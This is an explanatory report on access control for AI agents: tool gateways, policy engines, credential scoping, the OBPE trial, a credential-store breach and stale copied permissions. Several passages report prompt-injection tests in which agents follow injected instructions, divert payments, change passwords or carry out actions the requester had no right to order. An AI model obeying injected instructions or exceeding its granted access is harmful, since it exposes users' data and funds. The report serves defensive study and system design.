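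AgentCore Policy, an AWS product that applies Cedar rules to agents' tool calls, both hides tools and refuses calls. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the gateway lists a tool if the policy would let the caller use it in at least some circumstances. The gateway can't be more exact at that stage because it doesn't yet have the call's arguments. When a call arrives, the gateway evaluates it in full and may refuse it even though the tool was listed. Pan and Hou's system hides much less. It shows every member of a customer organization all the tools that the organization has published, and applies its restrictions when somebody calls one. This is sound access control, but it probably leads to more failed calls.

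### Rules on tools, arguments, records and fields

The rules in a policy can refer to a call in more or less detail:

| Rule on | Example for Dana's agent | What the gateway needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | May call `list_issues` but not `delete_issue` | The tool's name |
| Argument | May call `list_issues` only if `project` is A, B or D | The values in the call |
| Record | May receive an issue only if it is in A, B or D | Facts about the stored issue |
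| Field | May receive an issue's title but not its reporter's email address | The structure of the reply |

In *Connector permissioning* (June 2026), the company Context describes the gateway of its own agent platform, which is built around permissions for individual tools. The account includes no test results. An administrator can let a data-analysis agent search and read in one data warehouse and withhold the tools that create, send or delete. For each call, the platform checks the principal, the tool, the scope, the severity of the operation and any approval. The gateway then attaches the stored credential and calls the warehouse, which applies its own permissions to the role behind that credential. Context describes these as two independent checks, and a call has to pass both. If the agent needs a tool outside its grant, it sends the person who invoked it a request that names the tool,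 the scope and the severity.

In this arrangement, the warehouse controls which tables a permitted query can reach. This works well if the credential's role has narrow access. However, Context also supports a credential shared by the whole workspace, in which case an agent with permission to run read-only queries can read any table that credential can access.

AgentCore Policy can also restrict a tool's arguments. AWS made it available to all customers on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), and the description here is again the vendor's. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement is that only a user called John may process refunds, up to and including $500. The rule takes John's name from his access token and the amount from the call's arguments. However, its condition on the amount is `context.input.amount <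 500`, so it wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, but it shows how easily a formal rule can differ from the requirement it is meant to express.

Many useful limits depend on facts that a tool call's arguments don't contain. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool in AgentCore is an action and the only resource is the gateway itself. A rule can require that the argument `project` equals A, but it can't refer to project A as a resource that contains issues. If the agent calls `get_issue` with `id = 4821`, the call doesn't show which project the issue belongs to, so a rule on arguments would have to block the tool entirely or leave the decision to the tracker. A gateway with rules on records could look up the issue first, or read the reply and discard it if the issue is in the wrong project.

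An AgentCore policy applies only to MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts (prepared instructions) and resources (data for the model to read), and the gateway always lets these through. If a tracker offered its issues as resources, a policy on reading them would have no effect. The policy also doesn't block anything when an operator runs it in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends for testing rules before enforcing them. This mode helps operators find rules that would block legitimate work.

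OBPE has rules at all four levels. Its designers say the basic version of AgentCore Policy cannot modify requests and replies or hold a call for outside approval. They have an interest in the comparison, though they also say that AgentCore supports rules based on earlier events better than their own released software does. To provide the extra detail in OBPE, somebody must describe each target system's operations, records and fields, and revise the description whenever the system changes. An operator whose tracker already enforces Dana's permissions may not need most of this detail. It is more useful when the only available credential gives access to far more than the job requires.

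### The OBPE trial

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, a system for managing service requests. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each of 17 combinations of a model and a type of protection attempted every task three times, for 3,621 trials. Each trial started with a fresh copy of the data.

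The main comparison was between agents whose prompts had six data-handling rules and agents with the same prompts behind an OBPE gateway. Other agents had neither protection. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change. Software detected these failures from the recorded calls and the state of the simulated systems. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had done the task, with GPT-5 as an alternative judge. A trial counted as "safe-useful" if the agent made the expected tool calls and did the permitted work without a failure or revealing a protected fact through paraphrase.

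| Outcome, all four models | No protection | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data in context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the prompt rules, the agents' answers revealed much less protected data, but what the agents read and did barely changed. Most of the failures that OBPE prevented were cases of protected data entering the context. An operator who cares only about what reaches the user would see a smaller improvement, with exact disclosures falling from 3.7 to 0.2 per cent. Protected data in the context is still a risk, because an agent that has read a password can send it somewhere in its next call.

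These percentages give extra weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. The 71 tasks came from 35 scenarios; the largest had 12 tasks, and 23 had only one each. Millstone and colleagues therefore also compared each task with and without OBPE, averaged the differences within each scenario, and weighted all scenarios equally. By this measure, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), which is a better estimate of its effect than the raw gap of 57.4 points. Reductions for individual models ranged from 32.4 to 49.3 points. Safe-useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2), or by 19.1 (6.9 to 32.2) based on GPT-5's assessments.

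A few trials lacked outcomes, but the reduction is still 33.8 points under the least favourable assumption about them. Excluding 116 trials with a query fault in the simulated systems lowers the estimated reduction only to 40.5 points.

The fall in task fulfilment, from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, is largely explained by the twelve tasks that should end in a denial (ten) or a hold (two) under the policy. Agents behind OBPE completed none of these tasks, which make up 17 per cent of the suite, close to the size of the whole fall. The agents succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time on the 54 tasks where the gateway should change the request or the reply, and 90.0 per cent of the time on the remaining five, where it should change nothing. Five tasks are far too few to show how often a gateway interferes with ordinary work.

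In 20 of the tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker that could reword its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs against agents with prompt rules, and in 2 of 227 runs against agents that also had OBPE.

The researchers then added OBPE's protections one layer at a time, using only Sonnet with the prompt rules:

| Protections | Trials without a failure | Task fulfilled | Safe-useful |
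|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing calls, narrowing queries, filtering records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also masking whole fields and restricting writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also masking patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With every scenario counted equally, removing fields prevented failures in another 9.9 per cent of cases, masking fields and restricting writes in another 7.8, and masking patterns in another 11.5. More than half of the trials failed when the gateway controlled only calls and whole records. This is the paper's strongest argument for filtering the contents of replies, at least where permitted records contain secrets. The perfect score in the last row depends on the secrets in these tasks having recognizable patterns, and Millstone and colleagues don't claim that masking finds every secret in free text.

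They also tried an alternative that seemed cheaper, having Claude Haiku 4.5 review each of the agent's messages and replace it if necessary. With this reviewer, 58.6 per cent of Sonnet's trials failed, compared with none under OBPE. With equal weights, the difference was 43.4 points (27.7 to 59.3). Much of this difference follows from the definition of failure, because a reviewer that sees only the agent's messages can't keep data out of the agent's context or undo a change. The results for useful work are more informative. Safe-useful completion was 19.7 per cent with the reviewer and 63.0 per cent with OBPE, while plain task fulfilment was 58.7 per cent with the reviewer and 66.2 per cent with OBPE. The reviewer sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal, and it needed 930 extra model calls.

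All the researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of OBPE, but they have released their code, tasks and transcripts so others can check the analysis. A bigger limitation is that they chose tasks that nearly all required the policy to act, and they had the right policy in place before the trial began. The trial is good evidence that a gateway can enforce a suitable policy much more reliably than a prompt can. It doesn't show how many failures a gateway would prevent in a normal week's work, or how often a real organization would write the policy correctly.

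### Agents that already resist the attack

The July 2026 paper on *aiAuthZ* includes a small test in which a gateway was much less useful. The test used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines a user's request with an injected instruction. The author ran 20 such pairs per condition with two then-current models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Neither model completed an attack, even with no defence. The gateway's main rule allowed payments only to known payees, so it also refused a legitimate first payment to a new one. This reduced the share of tasks completed when no attack was present from 100 to 80 per cent for both models. One refused payment had such a large effect only because the test had very few tasks.

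The models did not fully resist the attacks, even where the success rate was zero. With the gateway running, they made seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, and the gateway blocked them all. Fable 5 completed none of the users' own tasks while under attack, with or without a defence. Gemini 3 Flash completed 60 per cent of them with no defence and 40 per cent with the gateway. The other defence tested, spotlighting, worked inside the prompt. Two of the 20 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded with it, though none had succeeded without it.

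Resistance to one attack doesn't carry over to others. In another experiment in the same paper, 15 models faced eight requests for actions the requester had no right to order. Fable 5 refused all eight, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused only four. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made. The author acknowledges that this result was certain in advance, because the policy denied the requester those tools.

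Gateways make a clearer difference for models that follow injected instructions. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, tested a Gemma and a Llama model on the same benchmark. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 46.5 per cent of the banking pairs for Gemma and 44.1 per cent for Llama, and in 70.5 and 59.0 per cent of the pairs in a workplace-chat suite. With the checks, none of the attacks that the benchmark counts led to a malicious change in either suite. In the travel suite, one attack led to a malicious change with Gemma and two did with Llama.

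The benchmark did not count all the harm. In the banking tasks, injected instructions still diverted payments to payees the user had paid before. A rule that allows payments to known payees does not block these, because the gateway cannot determine from the call whether the user or an attacker chose the payee.

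## When an added check can only reduce access

If a call has to pass both the platform's check and the tracker's, it succeeds only when both allow it. Let *P* be the set of operations that the platform's policy permits, and *C* the set that the tracker permits to the principal behind the credential. The agent's effective access, *E*, is the intersection of the two:

*E* = *P* ∩ *C*

Anything in an intersection belongs to both sets, so *E* never includes anything outside *C*, even if the platform's policy is badly written. If *P* permits everything, *E* equals *C*, and the agent has the same access it would have without a platform-side check.

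Someone deciding whether to connect an agent usually cares more about the user's own permissions, *U*. *P* ∩ *C* is sure to stay within *U*, whatever *P* contains, if and only if *C* is within *U*. If *C* contains even one operation that *U* lacks, a policy that permits that operation gives the user new access. An administrator can try to keep such operations out of *P* by hand, but that means maintaining a second copy of the tracker's permissions. The alternative is to check *U* on every call as well, since *P* ∩ *C* ∩ *U* can't contain anything outside *U*.

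All this assumes that no route to the tracker bypasses the checks, and that both checks evaluate the operation the tracker actually performs. It also applies only to a single call, under the permissions in force at that moment.

### Dana's agent with two credentials

Dana may read projects A, B and C and edit A and B. The platform's policy lets her reporting agent read A, B and D and edit A. (The set *C* has nothing to do with project C.) What the agent can do depends on the credential:

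| Arrangement | What the tracker permits | What succeeds | New to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's delegated token | Read A, B, C; edit A, B | Read A, B; edit A | Nothing |
| A service account | Read and edit A, B, C, D | Read A, B, D; edit A | Read D |
| The service account, with Dana's permissions checked too | Read and edit A, B, C, D | Read A, B; edit A | Nothing |

If the delegated token's scopes cover reading and editing, three permissions remain. The tracker blocks the agent from reading project D, and the platform blocks it from reading project C or editing project B.

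The platform's check reduces the service account's eight permissions to four, so the vendor could truthfully tell Dana's security department that it had halved the account's access. The remaining four permissions, although fewer than Dana's own five, are not a subset of them. She can therefore use the agent to read project D, which the tracker would refuse to show her if she signed in herself.

Checking Dana's permissions as well brings the total back to three. The gateway must either look up those permissions in the tracker during the call or keep a copy of them. If Dana leaves project B on Monday and the copy isn't updated until Friday, the agent can keep showing her project B until then, because the service account still has access to it.

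### The baseline for a claim about narrowing

Context, the agent platform with permissions for individual tools, describes its checks as narrowing access in front of the target system and adds, "It does not widen it." This is correct relative to the credential, because the agent can do only what both the credential and its own grant allow. But a user can still gain access through the agent. When a whole workspace shares one credential, a colleague with no account in the warehouse can receive whatever the agent can access. Context also describes an agent's query as the same query a person would run, with more checks in front of it, but the warehouse would have refused that query from this colleague.

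Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to data in Microsoft's cloud services, uses one name for the same two baselines. An application can hold `Files.Read.All` as a delegated permission or as an application permission. In Microsoft's example, an application with the delegated permission acting for a user called Tom can read only the files that Tom can already access. With the application permission, it can read any file in the organization. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the delegated case as the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do. An administrator who sees only the name `Files.Read.All` can't tell which permission they are approving.

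*C* may also include more than the application's listed Graph permissions because, according to Microsoft, an application can get further privileges by owning a resource or holding a role. However, Microsoft blocks some high-risk Graph permissions for agent identities, so an administrator can't add them to *C*.

Each added check puts another set into the intersection, so *E* = *P* ∩ *C* becomes *E* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*, and each new set can only remove operations. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) applies this to a chain of agents that delegate to one another. It limits the last agent's authority to the intersection of all the scopes along the chain, and presents this limit as an established constraint rather than a discovery.

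An added check also has to restrict access when its evidence is missing. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that adds a check to an existing authorization system. A call must pass the old rules, come with a valid certificate of what the user wants, and be consistent with that certificate. If the certificate is missing or has expired, the gateway denies the call or asks for clarification instead of falling back on the old rules alone. A fallback would still keep the agent within the old limits, but anyone who could make the certificate unavailable could bypass the new check.

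### An owner's ceiling

Dana's example needs only sets of permitted operations, but a real gateway may also change the request and filter the reply, and several people may write its rules. Millstone and colleagues use the model behind OBPE, the design that sharply reduced failures in its trial, to work out when such a gateway can only narrow access.

In this model, three limits apply to an agent's access. The data owner's policy, *S*, sets the most that any further rule may leave permitted. The policy for a particular agent, *P*ₐ, which the agent's builder typically writes, can only narrow what *S* permits. The credential's permissions, *C*, form an outer limit, because the tracker can still reject a call that the gateway permits.

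The gateway takes the details of a call and any trusted outside facts that the rules use, and produces a plan. The plan contains a decision (deny, hold or permit the call), the request to send, and instructions for filtering the reply.

When several rules affect the same part of the plan, the gateway applies their *meet*, the least restrictive result that satisfies all of them. The meet of two lists of visible fields is the fields that appear on both. The meet of two maximums is the lower one, and the meet of two search conditions is the condition that both hold.

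Suppose the tracker's owner lets agents list issues and see each issue's title, status and assignee. The policy for Dana's agent restricts it to project A, allows at most 100 results, and lists title, status and priority as visible fields. The agent asks for 250 open issues:

| Part of the plan | Owner policy alone | With the agent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Open issues | Open issues in project A |
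| Maximum number | 250 | 100 |
| Visible fields | Title, status, assignee | Title, status |

Priority appears in the agent policy, but the owner never released it, so it stays out.

The narrower search can still return an issue that the broader one would have missed. If the owner's plan returns the first 250 open issues in the tracker, only ten of them might be from project A. The narrower plan may return 100 issues from project A, including 90 from further down the list. This adds no permission, because the owner policy already allowed searches that would find those 90. The guarantees therefore compare what two plans allow rather than the contents of particular replies.

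### Five conditions

Write Π(*S*, *P*ₐ) for the set of exchanges that the plan allows under both policies, and Π(*S*) for the set it allows under the owner policy alone. An exchange here includes the action and arguments that reach the tracker and the fields and values that may come back. Millstone and colleagues want to show that Π(*S*, *P*ₐ) ⊆ Π(*S*), and they state five conditions, O1 to O5, on which the argument depends:

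- **O1, identity and mediation.** The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the call's arguments, and every request and reply passes through the gateway. The connector must expose every field that a rule may inspect or change.
- **O2, default denial and fixed inputs.** If no rule in *S* permits a call, the decision is to deny it. A comparison of two plans must use the same credential, the same description of the target system and the same outside facts.
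- **O3, stable stages.** If the agent's search is *q* and a rule adds condition *t*, the gateway sends *q* ∧ *t*, meaning that both must hold. It keeps a record *r* only if both policies do, φₛ(*r*) ∧ φₐ(*r*). It filters records before it removes fields, enforces the maximum number on the reply, and applies text masks in a fixed order.
- **O4, safe writes.** The gateway may leave a field out of an update only if the target system then keeps the stored value. It may adjust a number only in a direction that the connector declares to be stricter, and it may never insert a default.
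- **O5, trusted state and held calls.** The outside facts stay fixed while the gateway works out one plan. A held call sends nothing, and a later approval covers only the complete request that the gateway stored.

O3 can be hard to meet because an added condition may not restrict the whole search. Suppose the agent searches for `status = open OR priority = high`, and the gateway appends `AND project = A`. Most query languages apply AND before OR, so the tracker returns open issues from any project, along with high-priority issues from project A. Putting brackets around the agent's search fixes this, provided the connector's author knows how the tracker's query language handles them. If the connector can't guarantee that both the agent's search and the added condition will apply, O3 requires it to deny the call.

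The declaration in O4 is necessary because a lower number isn't always safer. Lowering a payment reduces what the agent can spend, but lowering a retention period makes the system delete data sooner.

### Three propositions and a short proof

Proposition 1 is that the order of the rules doesn't affect the plan. This holds for meets because *r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ = *r*₂ ∧ *r*₁. Repeating a rule also changes nothing. Limits of 50 and 100 results give 50 whichever the gateway reads first. Order can matter for rules that rewrite text, because one mask can change the text that another searches for. O3 fixes the order of masks so that their result is repeatable.

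Under Proposition 2, adding a restriction can't enlarge the plan once the owner has permitted the call. If *M* is the current result for one part of the plan and *r* is the new restriction, then *M* ∧ *r* ≤ *M*, where ≤ means "allows no more than". The proposition doesn't cover new permit rules, which aren't restrictions, or masks that leave part of a value visible. One mask might show the first six digits of a card number and another the last four, and neither shows less than the other in any useful sense.

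Proposition 3 is the ceiling itself:

Π(*S*, *P*ₐ) ⊆ Π(*S*)

The proof has two cases. If no rule in *S* permits the call, the gateway denies it whatever *P*ₐ contains, so the plan is the same with or without *P*ₐ. If *S* permits the call, *P*ₐ can keep that decision or change it to a hold or a denial. Its other restrictions are applied through meets, which by Proposition 2 can't widen the request or the reply. In both cases, the plan with *P*ₐ allows only exchanges that were already allowed without it.

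O1 adds the credential's limit, so an exchange *t* can take place only if the credential and the plan both allow it, that is, *t* ∈ *C* ∩ Π(*S*, *P*ₐ). This is the original intersection with the gateway's plan in place of *P*.

The agent policy may still contain permit rules. If the owner releases records from projects A and B, and the agent policy keeps only those from A, someone can add a rule to the agent policy that also keeps B and D. Records from B will then get through, but records from D won't, because φₛ still excludes them. The agent can access more than before, but only records the owner releases.

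*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a similar theorem in which users set the ceilings. If a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected effect, and all the authority in use, including delegated authority, lies within ceilings that the user issued, then every protected effect falls within at least one of those ceilings. The paper notes that this doesn't ensure that an action serves the user's intent, nor does it prevent information from flowing between separately permitted actions.

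What Dana can read through the agent depends on who sets the ceiling. OBPE's propositions limit the agent to what the owner's policy and the credential allow, but neither has to lie within *U*. If the owner lets the reporting agent read project D and a service account supplies the credential, all three propositions can hold while Dana reads a project that the tracker denies her. To prevent this, the owner's policy has to include a condition on Dana's own permissions, or the call has to use her token. A ceiling that Dana issued herself would also need a check that she holds the permissions in it.

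A proof about the model doesn't show that the software follows it. Millstone and colleagues tested the released code against 25 requirements in 352 combinations. They introduced faults on purpose, and the tests caught all 23 that changed the gateway's behaviour. This is good evidence for the parts they tested, but the functions for adjusting a number in a write and for dropping an unsafe field ran only in synthetic tests, because the Jira and ServiceNow connectors never use them. Existing analysis tools can compare Cedar's permit and forbid rules, but they can't prove Proposition 3, because two policies may permit the same calls and still release different fields.

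### Rules joined by OR

Adding a rule to a Cedar policy restricts access only if it is a `forbid` rule. An added `permit` rule can widen access, even though the longer, more detailed policy may seem more cautious. Suppose Dana's agent has a `permit` rule that covers project A, and somebody adds a second that covers open issues in every project. The first rule doesn't narrow the second, because Cedar allows a request if either one applies and no `forbid` rule does.

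Databases have the same trap. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains how that database combines several row-level security rules. It joins permissive policies with OR and restrictive policies with AND, and a new policy is permissive unless its author specifies otherwise. Suppose somebody wants an agent to see only open issues in project A and writes two policies:

```sql
CREATE POLICY project_a ON issues FOR SELECT
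  USING (project = 'A');

CREATE POLICY open_only ON issues FOR SELECT
  USING (status = 'open');
```

If a table has one open and one closed issue in each of projects A and B, the agent sees both project A issues with only the `project_a` policy. With both policies, it also sees the open issue in project B. Adding `AS RESTRICTIVE` to the second policy leaves only the open issue in project A, as the author intended.

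In general, with permissive policies *p* and restrictive policies *r*, PostgreSQL shows a row when:

(*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ *r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …

Adding a permissive policy can only add rows to what the agent sees, and adding a restrictive one can only remove them. At least one permissive policy has to grant access before restrictive policies can reduce it, according to *create policy*, the database company pgEdge's copy of the PostgreSQL reference page. If both policies in the example were restrictive, the agent would therefore see no rows.

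The permissive default makes sense for a table that several departments share, where each needs its own rule granting access. It is a poor fit for someone adding safeguards for an agent, who will probably expect the new condition to apply to everyone. The PostgreSQL documentation illustrates a restrictive policy with a rule that administrators must connect from the database's own machine. An administrator who connects over the network then sees no rows, even though an earlier permissive policy gives administrators every row.

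The same documentation describes a case where the access rules are correct but the database checks new data against an old permission. Alice lowers Mallory's clearance and, in the same transaction, puts new secret text into a row that Mallory could previously read. If Mallory's query starts just before Alice's transaction commits and asks to lock the row, the database can wait for the commit, fetch the new text and test it against Mallory's old clearance. The query then returns the secret. Intersecting two permission sets does not prevent this unless the system reads the permissions and the data they protect from a consistent state.

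### AWS boundaries and the resources outside them

AWS has a feature that seems suited to limiting what an agent's account can do. *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains that a boundary sets the maximum that policies attached to a user or role can grant. IAM is AWS's access control service, and a role is an identity that people or software take on for a session. If a boundary permits only storage, monitoring and virtual machines, and the user's own policy permits only creating new users, the user can do nothing because no action is permitted by both.

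AWS also lets administrators attach a policy to a resource, such as a stored password, that names who may use it. For requests within one account, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives the result of combining a user's policies with a resource's policies as a union: permission from either is enough. When the resource's policy names an individual user, that permission isn't subject to the boundary's implicit denials, meaning operations that the boundary simply doesn't mention. Only an explicit denial blocks it. With *I* for the user's own policies, *B* for the boundary, *R* for the resource's policies and *X* for everything that any policy explicitly denies, the user's effective access is:

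((*I* ∩ *B*) ∪ *R*) − *X*

The boundary limits *I*, as the name of the feature suggests, but it doesn't limit *R*.

AWS illustrates this with an employee called Nikhil. His boundary permits several services and explicitly denies one storage bucket that holds logs. Even if the bucket's own policy grants him access, he can't use the bucket, because the explicit denial overrides the grant. His boundary doesn't list Secrets Manager, a service for passwords and keys, but he can still read a secret if that secret's own policy lets him.

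The result also depends on how the resource's policy identifies the caller. The boundary's implicit denials apply if the policy names a role, but not if it names a specific session of that role. An administrator could test an agent's boundary with a policy that names the role, see the request refused as expected, and later find the same request allowed because a colleague changed the policy to name the session.

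Explicitly denying access to everything the agent must never touch would close this gap. AWS also has organization-level policies that restrict every request by a principal in an account. Either is a safer limit on an agent than a boundary that only lists what it permits, at least where other people can write policies on resources.

### A missing label

Rules that only remove data can also release more than intended if one removes what another needs. If a gateway stripped the `confidential` field from every issue before it withheld the issues marked confidential, it would find no marks and release every issue. The order in O3 prevents this.

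Research on access control found this problem long before LLM agents. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) describes a policy that denies a request from someone with both French and Austrian nationality, but allows it if the request omits the Austrian nationality. That information might be missing because of a transmission error or an expired certificate, or because the person conceals it, which the paper calls an attribute hiding attack.

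*Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) calls a policy monotonic if removing information from a request never leads to a better decision for the requester. *PTaCL* (2011), which presents a policy language, proves a version of this property for policies built from a restricted set of operators. If such a policy allows part of a request, it also allows the full request. The proof requires the system to allow a request only when "allow" is the sole possible result.

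For a gateway, much of this depends on how its rules are worded. The rule "Release the issue unless it is marked confidential" fails open when the mark disappears, while "Release the issue only if it is marked as cleared" fails closed. The second rule takes more work because somebody has to mark every harmless issue, and an operator with 50,000 old issues may reasonably refuse. With the first rule, the system's security also depends on the order of the filters and the completeness of the connector's data.

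### Narrow plans and broader requests

The target system can also change more than the plan allows. If the gateway removes the priority field from an update and the tracker resets missing fields, the gateway's edit causes the agent to change a field that no rule let it change. O4 rules this out in principle, but OBPE's released software relies on the connector's description of what happens to omitted fields and doesn't verify it. The evidence that its write restriction works comes only from Jira's partial updates, which leave omitted fields unchanged.

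The OBPE trial had a fault of this kind in its own searches. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the gateway combined the agent's search with the policy's condition, but the simulated target system couldn't evaluate the combined query properly. In 65 of these trials, the system fell back on a broader filter than the plan specified. In the other 51, the fallback lost the sort order, which can change which records appear when the number of results is limited.

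The researchers report the fault as a breach of O3. The policy decision was correct, and the fault lay in the system that executed the search. Leaving out the 116 trials lowers the gain in safe and useful work by less than one percentage point with either judge, so the trial's conclusions still hold. None of the agents with prompt rules and OBPE received protected data in its context, so the broader searches caused no such failure. This is plausibly because the gateway filters the reply regardless of which search the target system ran.

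A gateway that narrowed only the outgoing search would not have had that second check. Millstone and colleagues say that Redpanda's production connectors deny a call when they can't join the conditions safely, but they present this as background, and the 352 combinations in their software tests didn't include this fallback.

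## How the added layer can create new access

A check in front of the tracker can't expand what a call may do, provided the call passes through it. But a platform also stores credentials, may keep its own copy of the tracker's data, and delivers answers to places where the tracker doesn't control access. Any of these can give people new access, even if the gateway correctly allows or denies every call.

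### Credentials in one place

On 19 April 2026 Vercel, which hosts web applications, disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems. The attack began at Context, the company whose permissions for individual tools were described earlier. According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), the company released a consumer product called the AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let the agents act in their other applications.

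In March 2026 Context found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and shut the environment down. It did not learn until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the consumer product's users. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings in Google Workspace (Google's mail and document service for organizations) appear to have allowed this.

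Together, the two companies' bulletins give this route:

Context's AWS environment → employee's OAuth token → employee's Google Workspace account → employee's Vercel account → Vercel's internal systems → customers' environment variables

Environment variables are settings that an application reads, and they often include database passwords and keys for other services. Vercel's customers can mark a variable as sensitive to protect its value from being read back. The attacker listed and decrypted variables that were not marked this way. Vercel (2026) told the affected customers to replace the exposed credentials and warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen key might still give access to a production system elsewhere. It later found a few more compromised accounts and closed the incident on 16 October. Neither bulletin explains how the token led to control of the employee's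 Google account, so the breadth of the permissions may be only part of the cause.

An agent on a platform can do only what both the platform's policy and the credential allow, *P* ∩ *C*. Someone who steals the credential can do everything in *C*, because they can use it without going through the platform that enforces the policy. If a platform stores many people's credentials, one break-in can expose them all. According to Vercel, the compromise of Context's Google app potentially affected hundreds of users across many organizations. Context is a small maker of office software, and those users' employers had no reason to think of it as part of their access control.

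Context published a description of its gateway on 6 June, seven weeks after the disclosure. The description is about its current platform, which *Security Update* says is separate from the consumer product and runs in customers' own environments. The incident is therefore not evidence that this gateway failed, but it is a good test of what the description covers.

In *Agents with zero credentials* (2026), the agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that receives a single key. The key covers the actions granted for one task, expires with the session and works only through Context's proxy, which attaches the real credential. An attacker who takes over the sandbox can therefore do only what the task already permitted. This is a strong defence against a compromised agent, but it does much less against an intruder who gets into the proxy's credential store. Context claims that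 its platform only narrows access, but that claim doesn't cover a credential copied from the store.

A similar limitation applies to settings that narrow a credential inside the proxy. For example, administrators of Anthropic's agent for Slack can restrict each of its credentials to one host, one part of a site or read-only requests. The proxy enforces those restrictions, so a stolen copy of the credential would still carry whatever access the underlying account has.

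This route is closed completely only if the target system refuses the credential from anyone except the gateway, for instance by requiring proof of a private key that never leaves the gateway. Even then, an intruder who controls the gateway can send requests through it. It is more dependable to keep *C* itself small, with narrow scopes and short lifetimes that the target system enforces. Google Workspace administrators can also limit which outside applications employees may connect, so that the company's decision doesn't rest on one person clicking "Allow All".

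### Copied data and old permissions

Some platforms answer questions from a copy of the data instead of calling the target system. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes "synced" connectors for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant. A synced connector reads an outside system, such as a wiki or an issue tracker, and stores its contents in a search index. Each item has an access control list, and Copilot is supposed to answer a person's question using only items that the person may see in the original system.

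This makes it possible to search many systems at once, but the original system no longer checks access. Microsoft's software enforces a copy of the access list instead, so errors in the copy can lead to wrong access decisions.

The list may be out of date. Microsoft warns that permission changes can take up to 24 hours to appear. Its documentation also describes a worse case, in which incremental crawls, which read only what has changed instead of reading everything again, did not update permissions. Suppose the owner of a page removed most of its readers and then added confidential figures. An incremental crawl could copy the new figures into the index but keep the old list of readers, so the removed readers could see the figures. In the PostgreSQL example with Alice and Mallory, new data was also checked against an old permission, but the gap lasted only as long as a transaction.

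Microsoft has since changed this. Its product roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) announced more frequent permission updates, with general release planned for July 2026, and an archive of the roadmap shows the entry as launched by 20 October. The entry doesn't mention deletions. For the connector to Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, Microsoft says that only a full crawl removes items deleted at the source from the index.

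A copied list of permissions can also be wrong even when it is recent. In August 2025, G.A. (*Anyone has experience with Confluence Copilot connector?*) described a trial of Copilot with Confluence, Atlassian's wiki software, in which users could see content in Copilot that Confluence blocked for them. A second administrator, whose company had set up the connector some months earlier, reported that page names and summaries had reached people without access. G.A. first suspected that Copilot was applying the permissions of the administrator account that had read the wiki. In October, G.A. reported that Microsoft's engineers had instead explained that Confluence's interface returned only the permissions set on a whole space or inherited from above. If so, a restriction on a single page would never have reached the index, however often Microsoft refreshed it. These are two customers' accounts,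 and the explanation is second-hand, but the fault is plausible for any connector that has to reconstruct another system's rules.

Such faults can also block access that people should have. If an administrator uses the simple setup for ServiceNow and an article has complex reading rules, the index may mark the article "Deny all", and nobody can find it. Users complain about the missing article and somebody repairs the connector, but people are less likely to report receiving an article they shouldn't see.

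The largest exposure can occur even when the software works as designed. Microsoft gives administrators two settings for a connection, "Only people with access to this data source" and "Visible to everyone". With the second, every employee can see every indexed item, regardless of the permissions in the original system. This is reasonable for a company handbook, but for a personnel wiki it would let the whole organization see everything the connector's account can read. An administrator who notices the mistake has to delete the connection and create it again, because the setting can't be changed.

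DataRobot's *ACL hydration* describes a faster way to keep copied permissions current. DataRobot, an AI software company, stores passages from documents in a vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning. It records each file's permissions on import, repeatedly checks Google Drive or SharePoint for changes, and filters search results for each user. The company expects an initial delay of about a minute and calls ten minutes unacceptable.

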